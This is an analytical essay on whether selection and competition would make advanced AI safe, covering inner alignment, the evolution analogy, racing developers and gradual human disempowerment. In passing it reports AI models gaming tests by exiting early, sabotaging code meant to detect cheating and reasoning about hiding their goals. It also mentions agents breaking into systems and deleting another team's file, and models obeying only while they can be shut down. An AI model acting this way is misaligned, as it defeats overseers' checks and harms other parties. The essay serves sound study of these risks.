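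In the parable, human society is the body and AI is the tumour, whereas in the optimistic version AI is the body and people are its cells. We can't determine from biology which picture is better. The parable also makes the outcome look safer than it is. One reader objected that cancer loses because it runs out of resources, which would not stop an AI that could supply its own. Bodies evolved their defences over hundreds of millions of years in which countless animals died of cancer, but humanity can't develop defences against AI through repeated fatal failures.

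### What would make people worth keeping?

An AI would have a reason to keep people alive if it needed something from them that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people have good reason to protect because they pollinate crops. But this reason applies most strongly to the bees that pollinate the crops. Beekeepers have looked after their honeybees while many wild bee species have declined.

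AI would also have a reason to treat people well if it could spread only when they did well. A bacterium that passes only from mother to offspring depends on the mother's health, and Lynch and colleagues find that such strict inheritance can align the interests of symbiont and host. Even then, symbionts evolved to exploit their hosts when the host population was small. An AI that served a single town, and that others copied only if the town prospered, would similarly depend on the town's well-being. It would lose this reason to care about the town if it could copy itself elsewhere.

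People could instead keep the power to refuse by controlling the electricity supply, the courts and the land. They could then insist on decent treatment even after their labour had lost its value. They would need to secure that control while AI still depended on them, because they would have little to bargain with afterwards.

Finally, AI might value people for their own sake. It would then have a reason to keep them when they were no longer useful, as families keep old dogs that can't work, but it would still need enough resources and security to do so. This is also the condition most closely tied to how well people live. An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep workers fit for the job, but no reason to care whether they were happy or free, unless that made them work better.

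## Does selecting for good behaviour produce good goals?

An AI that valued people for their own sake would have a reason to keep them after they stopped being useful. Developers try to give AI such values by rewarding good behaviour, and both arguments that selection will make AI safe assume this works. Heylighen expects users to favour helpful systems, and Boudry and Friederich think developers can breed obedient ones. Alignment researchers object that selection acts only on what a system does in the conditions where someone measures it. Systems with very different goals can behave identically in those conditions.

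*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward each time it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same reward, so the rewards do not favour the first. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, where the second agent still navigates well but heads for the red objects and ignores the doors.

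### Being selected for something and aiming at it

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose a shape that does so, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to distinguish what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. A neural network that labels photographs is usually like the bottle cap. But training might also produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks the one that scores best by its own standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its standard is its inner goal.

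They describe the relation between training and the inner goal in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, π is a policy (a rule for turning observations into actions), E is an average, and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. O_base is the measure that developers train on, and O_mesa is the system's inner goal. In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the developers' measure. In the second, the system adopts whichever policy best serves its inner goal. The inner goal affects the training score only through the policy, so two inner goals that lead to the same policy in training get the same score.

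Developers can therefore fail in two ways. The measure may be a poor proxy for what they want, or the measure may be fine but the system may learn a different goal that happened to score well on it. Alignment researchers call these the outer and inner alignment problems.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second with cleaning robots that all clean well in training. One wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, another wants to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, and another wants less stuff to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Later, the sweeping robot scatters its dust so that it can sweep again, and the vacuuming robot sucks the soil out of a potted plant. The robot with the false belief stops cleaning when it learns that the dirt still exists.

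Training could produce a wrong goal even when the right one scores just as well, because the wrong goal can be easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid the table leg without that reasoning. A weaker argument is that many goals fit the training data and only a few of them are what developers had in mind. Counting goals is a poor guide to which one a system will learn, for the same reason that counting states was a poor guide to whether it would seek power.

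### The human example

The children in that comparison come from human evolution, the alignment researchers' main case. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose genes spread best through their own offspring and their relatives' (high inclusive genetic fitness). Yet the people it produced don't try to leave as many descendants as they can, as contraception shows. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen, but they say they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

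Nate Soares relies on it more heavily in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When humans became able to reason about it, they still didn't eat and have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects AI to go through a similar change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks a system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the conditions of its training, as human abilities did when people reached the Moon with no evolutionary history of rocketry, but that its good behaviour will not carry over.

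Soares argues that the difference arises because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing similar pulls a system's goals towards what people want. Wrong beliefs lead to failed predictions whatever the task. Instrumental convergence also applies, because a more capable system would notice that its trained willingness to be switched off gets in the way of its other aims.

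He concedes that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their methods. He also admits that his view inconveniently predicts that models will do well on alignment tests before the turn, so he doesn't count good results as much evidence against it. That is consistent, but it means his argument has to rest on the analogy and on theory.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares use taste as an example. Ancestors who ate energy-rich food left more descendants, and people inherited a liking for sweetness. People later made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone studying early humans would have struggled to predict diet drinks, even knowing exactly what natural selection favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that knowing what a powerful AI was trained to do doesn't let developers predict what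 it will want, and that its wants are very unlikely to leave room for people.

The diet cola example is not enough to get from "unpredictable" to "very unlikely to leave room for people". Most people who drink diet cola still eat, so an unpredicted taste has not replaced the behaviour that selection favoured.

### Does training work like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison should be dropped altogether. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points out that natural selection shapes a person's genome rather than their thoughts. The genome builds a brain, and the thoughts come from what that brain learns. A brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while evolution takes a single step per generation. Most animals lose all that learning when they die. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth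 of it through culture, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than evolution could have added it.

On this account, human abilities rose sharply because nearly all of what brains learned had previously been lost. AI training has no similar loss to recover, because developers adjust the model's weights directly instead of running billions of steps of learning inside a system and then deleting the result. Pope compares people who reason from evolution to carmakers who worry that their cars will explode because a rival's did, when the rival had used landmines as hubcaps.

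He also objects to Soares's contraception example, which treats modern people as a system that was trained on the savannah and then released into cities. People alive today learned what to want in the modern world, not on the ancient savannah. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two models trained from scratch on different data, and it is no surprise when such models behave differently.

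Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, agrees that evolution is the wrong comparison. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) compares the human genome to code, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and the adult to the trained model. Engineers write the code, so they take the place of evolution.

This is a better match, but Byrnes says there are very difficult inner alignment problems either way. People don't simply adopt their brain's reward signals as goals. In a later essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) remarks that he doesn't want to take cocaine, though it would presumably set off those signals strongly. For a developer who hoped that rewarding a system for X would make it want X, this is another case in which the goal differed from the reward, this time with learning inside a single brain.

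Byrnes also changes the evolutionary story so that it avoids Pope's objections. He imagines a demigod named Ev, clever but not all-knowing, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them a learning brain and sensible innate drives, such as hunger and curiosity, tested them in the Africa of the time, and left. When she comes back, people are taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and satisfying their curiosity by exploring video games on the sofa. People still have all the drives she gave them, but they have changed the world, and in the new world those drives led to things she hadn't foreseen.

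Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, developers can watch their systems. Byrnes accepts that supervision while a system runs makes a big difference. He has less faith in testing beforehand, because an AI that keeps learning and inventing will face choices that neither it nor anyone else had thought of during the tests.

He also reports an opposing argument from Beren Millidge and Pope that good goals should generalise further than abilities. It is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. So an AI could learn people's preferences about things far beyond its present abilities. This seems right about what an AI could know, but the dispute is about whether it would act on that knowledge in unfamiliar circumstances. The plague example assumes a person who already cares.

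Pope goes too far when he says that nobody should cite evolution in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration, if the cause of the jump in human capabilities doesn't apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since any two cases differ somewhere in their causes. Pope's argument does, however, remove the main historical reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He still thinks rapid progress could come from AIs that do AI research or choose their own training data. He considers the second riskier because models get their values mostly from data.

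### Did people miss the target?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (Sotala, 2023) questions whether natural selection ever had a fixed goal for humans to depart from. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but the traits it favours keep changing. For example, selection may favour bacteria that make a poison and its antidote at one time, and bacteria that save energy by making neither at another. Natural selection gave people a mixture of desires, including a desire for children, rather than training them on a single goal. Most people still act on all of those desires. Developers could instead train an AI on one goal from the start, so Sotala expects AI to stick to its goal more reliably than people did.

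One of the replies to him states the alignment researchers' point well. Selecting for something, the commenter says, always also selects for everything equivalent to it in the conditions at hand. In a cold place, selecting for fitness is the same as selecting for thick fur. Training an AI on human values would likewise select for whatever was the simplest way to match human values on the training data. Keeping the target constant doesn't prevent this. The doors in the maze were always red, so selecting for seeking doors also selected for seeking red things.

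Another commenter, leogao, argues that old desires can lead to surprising new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't prescribe particular actions, so people have to work out how to act on them. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people built microscopes and international organisations and eradicated smallpox. Sotala answers that an ancient tribesman would have understood the motive and might have approved.

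Both are right, and the exchange shows that stable goals are not enough. The agent that pursued red things had the same goal throughout. Developers should hope that a goal lasts if it is the one they intended, but its persistence is a problem if it only resembled that goal in training.

A bolder objection is that evolution succeeded in aligning humans with reproduction. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, notes that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape, measured by copies of their genes. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to have found ruins of extinct intelligent species, but they haven't. Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024) similarly calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection".

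Commenters on Cannell's essay reply that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species shrinks. By that standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are failures, however many humans there are. This is correct biology, but it doesn't settle much, because evolution doesn't determine which standard we should use. For AI, what matters is what humans' evolutionary success corresponds to. A commenter on Grace's essay suggests that this success supports predicting that AIs will be good at continuing to exist, but not that they will do what people trained them to do.

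In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares tests how deep the supposed alignment goes by asking readers whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Anyone who really valued genetic fitness would accept. He also asks parents whether they would stop loving their children if the children exchanged their DNA for silicon. Few parents would, which suggests that their concern for their children, though it has served their genes well so far, could survive the complete loss of those genes.

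The human case shows only that intense selection for a result can produce intelligent beings who understand that result and don't pursue it. We can't infer from one case how often this happens or how bad the mismatch usually is, and the differences between evolution and training give little support to the idea that the mismatch will appear suddenly. The argument about mazes and doors doesn't depend on evolution.

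One difference from evolution favours developers. As Hubinger and colleagues note, early humans had no way to learn that genes existed, so they could hardly have come to value them. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, so it at least has the information it would need to adopt the right goal. But that knowledge may not be enough, since modern biologists understand genetic fitness and still use contraception.

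### Selecting on an imperfect score

The discussion so far has assumed that the measure of good behaviour is sound. In practice, developers, users and buyers all select on proxies, and simple arithmetic shows the effect.

Suppose each candidate AI has a true value V, but developers see only a score, V + E, where E is an error. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve), each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the highest score, about 2.3, is true value and the rest is error.

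Selection has worked here, because the winner is far better than an average candidate. It is only half as good as it looks, but choosing from more candidates would produce a better winner.

Suppose instead that scores are exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 cheats in a way that adds 10 points and is unrelated to its true value.

| Number of candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, one in 1,000 cheats |
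|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A group of 100 candidates usually contains no cheat, so the winner is the best candidate. A group of 1,000 contains at least one cheat 63 per cent of the time, and when there is a cheat, it almost always wins. A developer who picked from 100 candidates would therefore end up with a better AI than one who picked from 10,000. If some cheats also added far more points than others, very hard selection would find the biggest cheat, whose true value would on average be no higher than a random candidate's.

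Training adjusts one model in many small steps, rather than drawing candidates at random and keeping the best. Those steps are still a search for higher scores, and a longer search is more likely to find a flaw in the scoring. Whether more optimisation pressure helps therefore depends on whether exceptional quality is rarer than an exceptional way of faking it. Developers can make faking harder by fixing the scoring, which is easiest when they can see what went wrong.

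### What AI systems have learned

The maze with red doors was a thought experiment, but researchers soon produced real cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made this much rarer. The experiments used small networks that are now dated, but they showed that an agent can keep its skills when conditions change and still fail to pursue the intended goal, and that more varied training helps.

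Recent experiments on language models have produced less clear-cut results. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. One trick was to make a program exit early so that the testing software recorded a success.

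The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims in about half of its responses. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent, much as one would expect if selection shapes behaviour only in the conditions where it is applied.

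The most telling result came when MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Training had rewarded the same behaviour in both versions but produced different dispositions. The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks where it could, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in normal development.

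Good behaviour can carry over to new situations too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own, even though advising someone else is a rather different task from resisting temptation. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

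That last comparison is a small example of the proxy problem. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the two kinds of training were about equally good. The audits revealed a difference, but only because nobody had trained on the audits.

These studies are evidence against the idea that training produces goals at random. Models seem to learn broadly what sort of character they are supposed to be, and developers can influence what they learn. The studies also suggest that rewarding the right outputs is not enough, because what the models learned depended on how the training framed those outputs. They do not show what a model ultimately wants, if it wants anything, because the researchers also had to judge by behaviour. According to METR, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how they were scored, as one might expect of systems that had learned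 to care about the score.

### Useful and docile

The argument that AI will be safe because people select it for usefulness now looks weaker than the argument from breeding. Users judge a system by the results they notice, so they select for results that please them. This doesn't distinguish a system that cares about its users from one that has merely learned what they like. It also has little effect on how the system treats anyone else, or on what it would do if it no longer needed customers.

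Breeders look more closely, and breeding has sometimes changed animals' motives as well as their behaviour. A dog that greets its owner at the door seems genuinely pleased. Wolves already had feelings for the other members of their pack, and it was presumably easier for selection to extend those feelings to people than to produce an animal that could fake them. Similarly, language models have learned from human writing how kind people think and act, so training may only have to strengthen that pattern. The results of Kutasov and colleagues are consistent with this possibility, which is the best reason to think that developers could breed AI to be genuinely docile.

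But people have always bred dogs in conditions much like those the dogs would live in, and no dog has had the chance to take control from its owners. An AI that is loyal to people and one that obeys them only while they can switch it off will behave alike until people lose that ability. Developers could tell the two apart by giving the AI a fake chance to escape, but only if it didn't realise the chance was fake.

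## Does competition settle into an outcome that is good for people?

Even if developers found a reliable test to tell a loyal AI from one that obeys only while people can switch it off, running it would take time and money, and a developer that skipped it could release its models sooner. Whether loyal AI became common would therefore depend on how developers compete as well as on what they know.

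It is tempting to think that competition must settle down eventually, and that people could live with the result. Biologists have an exact definition of settling. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price, who had earlier published the Price equation, called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone follows it. If E(S, T) is what strategy S earns against strategy T, then S is stable when, for every alternative T,

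E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

A rare newcomer nearly always meets S, so it can't spread if S earns more against S than the newcomer does. If they earn the same, the result depends on which earns more against the newcomer in the few encounters where that happens. The definition doesn't require S to earn much.

### A race that nobody wants

Suppose AI developers compete in pairs, and each is either careful or hasty. Two careful developers share the market and avoid costly accidents. A hasty developer takes all of a careful rival's customers, while two hasty ones split the market and suffer the accidents. The table shows what a developer earns in each case.

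| | Against a careful rival | Against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 3 | 0 |
| Hasty developer | 4 | 1 |

A population of careful developers is not stable, because a hasty newcomer earns 4 while the others earn 3. Once all developers are hasty, the population is stable, since a careful newcomer would earn 0 while the others earn 1. If a share p of developers are careful, a careful one earns 3p on average and a hasty one earns 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is always one point more. If each kind multiplies at a rate set by its earnings and 1 per cent of developers start out hasty, the hasty ones are in the majority after 15 rounds. Average earnings fall from nearly 3 towards 1, although every developer would prefer that all of them were careful.

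Since the gap is always one point, a penalty of more than 1 point on haste makes care stable instead. A regulator that caught only one hasty developer in four would need a penalty of more than 4 points. The penalty would also have to reach every competitor. If one country fined its own developers 1.5 points for haste, they would become careful, but hasty developers abroad would still earn one point more and would gradually replace them.

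These earnings don't include harm that falls on everyone. Suppose there are 20 developers and each hasty one adds a 0.5 per cent chance per year of a disaster that ruins them all. Once all 20 are hasty, the chance of disaster is nearly 10 per cent a year and 63 per cent over ten years. Haste still spreads, because the disaster would ruin careful and hasty developers alike, and selection depends only on differences between them.

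Populations can evolve towards their own extinction in this way. In 2003 the biologists Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported experiments with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather to make spores when food runs out. Some strains made few spores by themselves but formed more than their share of the spores in a mixed group. These strains spread, and some populations then died out because too few cooperative cells were left.

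Selection may also never settle. The parasites and hosts in Tierra kept evolving in response to each other, and AI systems that attack and defend computers could do the same. Both sides could spend more every year without the defenders becoming any safer.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could destroy what people value even if all technology worked as intended. He imagined computer-based minds that can copy themselves. Minds that spent time on humour, love and art would have less time for work, so those that only worked would earn more and could afford more copies. In a bleaker version, minds hand one mental task after another to cheaper specialised software, until the economy is booming but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes would take a "singleton", a single authority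 at the top of the world order that could tax or ban the winning strategies. A democratic world government would be one example.

Boudry and Friederich expect instead that blind selection will matter less as intelligence grows. They note that humans and their livestock already make up more than 96 per cent of the weight of all mammals, and that people increasingly control how those animals breed. They ask why superintelligent AIs would leave their development to such a clumsy process when they could plan it themselves. One possible answer is that the AIs would be in the same position as the two developers, who can both see where haste leads, though neither can stop it alone. Even excellent foresight would not get the AIs out of this position unless they could make binding agreements or one of them could overrule the rest.

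The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways that people could lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019). One arises because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, so a police force that used AI to improve its figures might end up discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. Officials would correct the measures for a while, but the system would eventually become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would also pursue measurable goals. People would be getting richer, so they might never agree that something had gone wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

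In Christiano's other story, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence and perform well because doing so helps them gain it. They behave well until a war or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail together, and people can't regain control. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. His story about measurement is harder to dismiss because it assumes only obedient AIs and the kind of targets organisations already use.

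Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and explain why institutions might stop serving people at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, each organisation gains by replacing them. Organisations that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
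3. An organisation that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them. A strike by train drivers stops the trains, but a strike by people whose jobs machines have taken stops nothing.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in others. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has reason to write laws that suit them, and people without wages have less money to oppose those laws.

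A company's AI can do exactly what the director asks while the director does what competition rewards, so no AI has to disobey anyone at any step.

People may lose influence before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient, but the assistants shape their decisions in ways the human members wouldn't endorse on reflection, important work will drift away from human values even though people still nominally do it.

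*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the government in the fourth step to rentier states, which live on oil income instead of their citizens' labour. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public services and jobs, though their citizens have little say in how they are governed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on labour seems to allow rulers to ignore their people but not force them to, and strong institutions can prevent such neglect if they are in place before the income arrives. The paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI output while they still have a reason to care about citizens. The tax could support people who lost their jobs, but it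 would also make the government more dependent on AI.

Cultures have depended on human labour too. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Ideas that stop people from working or raising families have usually weakened the groups that held them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), an essay mostly critical of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that this check would disappear if machines did the work. A movement that wanted humanity to die out could then run a thriving economy.

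### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The same essay's main objection is that someone would still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax them. Most people might lose their influence, but the author sees no reason why the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would lose theirs if their AIs told them the truth and did what they wanted. The author guesses that complete disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

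This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it gives most people little reassurance. Ownership also gives less control than it seems to. Few people with a pension know what the companies it invests in are doing, and a director who disliked what a company had to do to survive could prevent it only by letting a rival replace the company.

The essay replies that the leaders are few enough to reach an agreement, and that they will probably meet repeatedly. Repetition does change the example of the two developers. Suppose each stays careful for as long as its rival does. Mutual care earns 3 a round, while a developer that turns hasty earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ (delta), care earns more when

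3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is more than 1/3. So a one in three chance of meeting again is roughly enough to keep both careful, if each can see what the other is doing. The agreement fails if a developer believes that its next model will put it permanently ahead, because it then has no later rounds to fear. At worst, the essay suggests, leaders could sit in bunkers while their AIs competed, and control the resources afterwards. People outside the bunkers would have less to look forward to.

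The author also tries to make the strongest opposing case. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete. People who worry about losing control use less AI and found fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others come to believe whatever justifies what they are already doing, such as that fulfilling an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good a use of resources as any. The people who would have objected gradually lose power without anyone forcing them out.

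Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback in which each loss of influence leads to another, but societies also produce feedback in the other direction, through conflict and organised opposition. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new military technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. The expectation of powerful AI might even cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

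Opposition makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but it might not succeed. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed because few people would understand what had gone wrong. People would also have to act while governments still needed them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the gradual pace helps, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then, perhaps with AI's help. That would be sensible if people kept the means to respond for as long as the problem lasted, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

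### Why flying and nuclear power became safer

Competition doesn't always reward haste. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, and that carelessness could ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting all its accidents, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

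Aviation and nuclear power became safe in different ways. Passengers choose their airline and pilots travel on the plane, so both have their lives at stake. A household can't tell which reactor its electricity came from, and an accident harms neighbours whether or not they are customers, so regulators have done more than customers to make nuclear power safe. AI seems closer to nuclear power, because a customer may profit from a reckless agent while somebody else bears the damage, as when Gray Swan's test agent deleted another team's file.

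Accidents in both industries are also hard to hide. Investigators can study the wreckage of a plane, and other airlines can learn from the findings. Some AI failures are as easy to see, such as a break-in at another company. But when a population loses its influence slowly, there is no single event to investigate, and users may be satisfied with a model that flatters them. Suing is also difficult when nobody can show which system caused the harm, or when the harm consists of many small effects.

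Only a handful of companies make large airliners or reactors, so regulators have been able to concentrate on them. The most advanced AI also comes from a handful of developers, which makes inspection practical. This advantage disappears once a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, because thousands of people can then change the model and even remove its safeguards.

The greatest difference may be time. Airliners and reactors stay in service for decades, so engineers can find and correct a design's faults, but lessons from one AI model may be out of date before a regulator has written them down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, observes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. He compares politicians to Treebeard, a very slow tree-like creature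 in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. Nuclear inspectors know which failures to look for, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause many kinds of harm, from bioweapons to the concentration of political power. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand large AI models. Boudry and Friederich still see no reason why wide use would breed selfish AI, because many people will test it against many different standards. They may be right about selfishness, but the two developers got into trouble because they were hasty, and this didn't require their AIs to be selfish.

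Some analysts think the safety rules for nuclear power became so strict that they held the industry back and left more of the market to fuels that pollute the air and warm the climate. Strict rules for a few AI companies could similarly move customers to developers that the rules don't cover.

### Changing what competition rewards

Regulation can make haste less profitable. Hendrycks, who expects competition to favour selfish AI, recommends regulation for this reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more generally that rules reward some uses of a technology and punish others. A safety test that every developer must pass works like the penalty in the example, as long as the test can detect haste and developers lose more by failing it than they gain from haste.

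Hendrycks also proposes using AIs to police other AIs. The main objection, made in Christiano's essay, is that people would have to automate the police as AI became more capable, and the automated police would come from the same kind of training and might seek influence too. Automation would be necessary because a system that polices others has to understand them better than they understand it. Using different models as monitors would help. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of offences and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1 per cent. Two copies of one model would tend to overlook the same things and might still miss nearly 10 per cent.

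Müller and colleagues, who warn about evolvable AI, want people to keep complete control of AI reproduction. A central authority that approved every copy of an advanced system would replace selection by the market with deliberate selection, like a breeder's. The authority could stop hasty developers everywhere, which no single company can do. But whoever ran it would have enormous power, and a mistake in its standards would affect every approved system at once.

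Amodei's proposals would change how fast selection works as well as what it favours. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

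If each round of development took three months, that wait would lengthen it to five or six. The 15 rounds that gave hasty developers a majority would then take six to seven and a half years instead of just under four. The delay alone wouldn't stop hasty developers from winning, but evaluators could use the time to find faults, and better detection would raise the expected penalty. Developers in countries without the rule would not have to wait.

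Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", called the plan "regulatory capture", which occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In the terms of the example, if complying with a rule cost a large company 0.1 and a small one 1.5, however careful each was, the rule would select for size instead of care. Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that Sacks expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but the models above it don't become less dangerous because they are cheaper to build.

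The suspicion is reasonable, and people who want regulation share it. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both object to who writes the rules, but that doesn't show that developers would be careful without any.

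Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability penalises harm without requiring officials to predict it, so it leaves less room for regulatory capture. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth 10 billion dollars takes a 1 per cent risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage, the expected damage is 10 billion dollars, but the company's expected loss is at most 100 million. It could expect to profit from any shortcut worth more than that. Liability would also offer no protection against a disaster that left no courts to enforce it.

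Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's ideas. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

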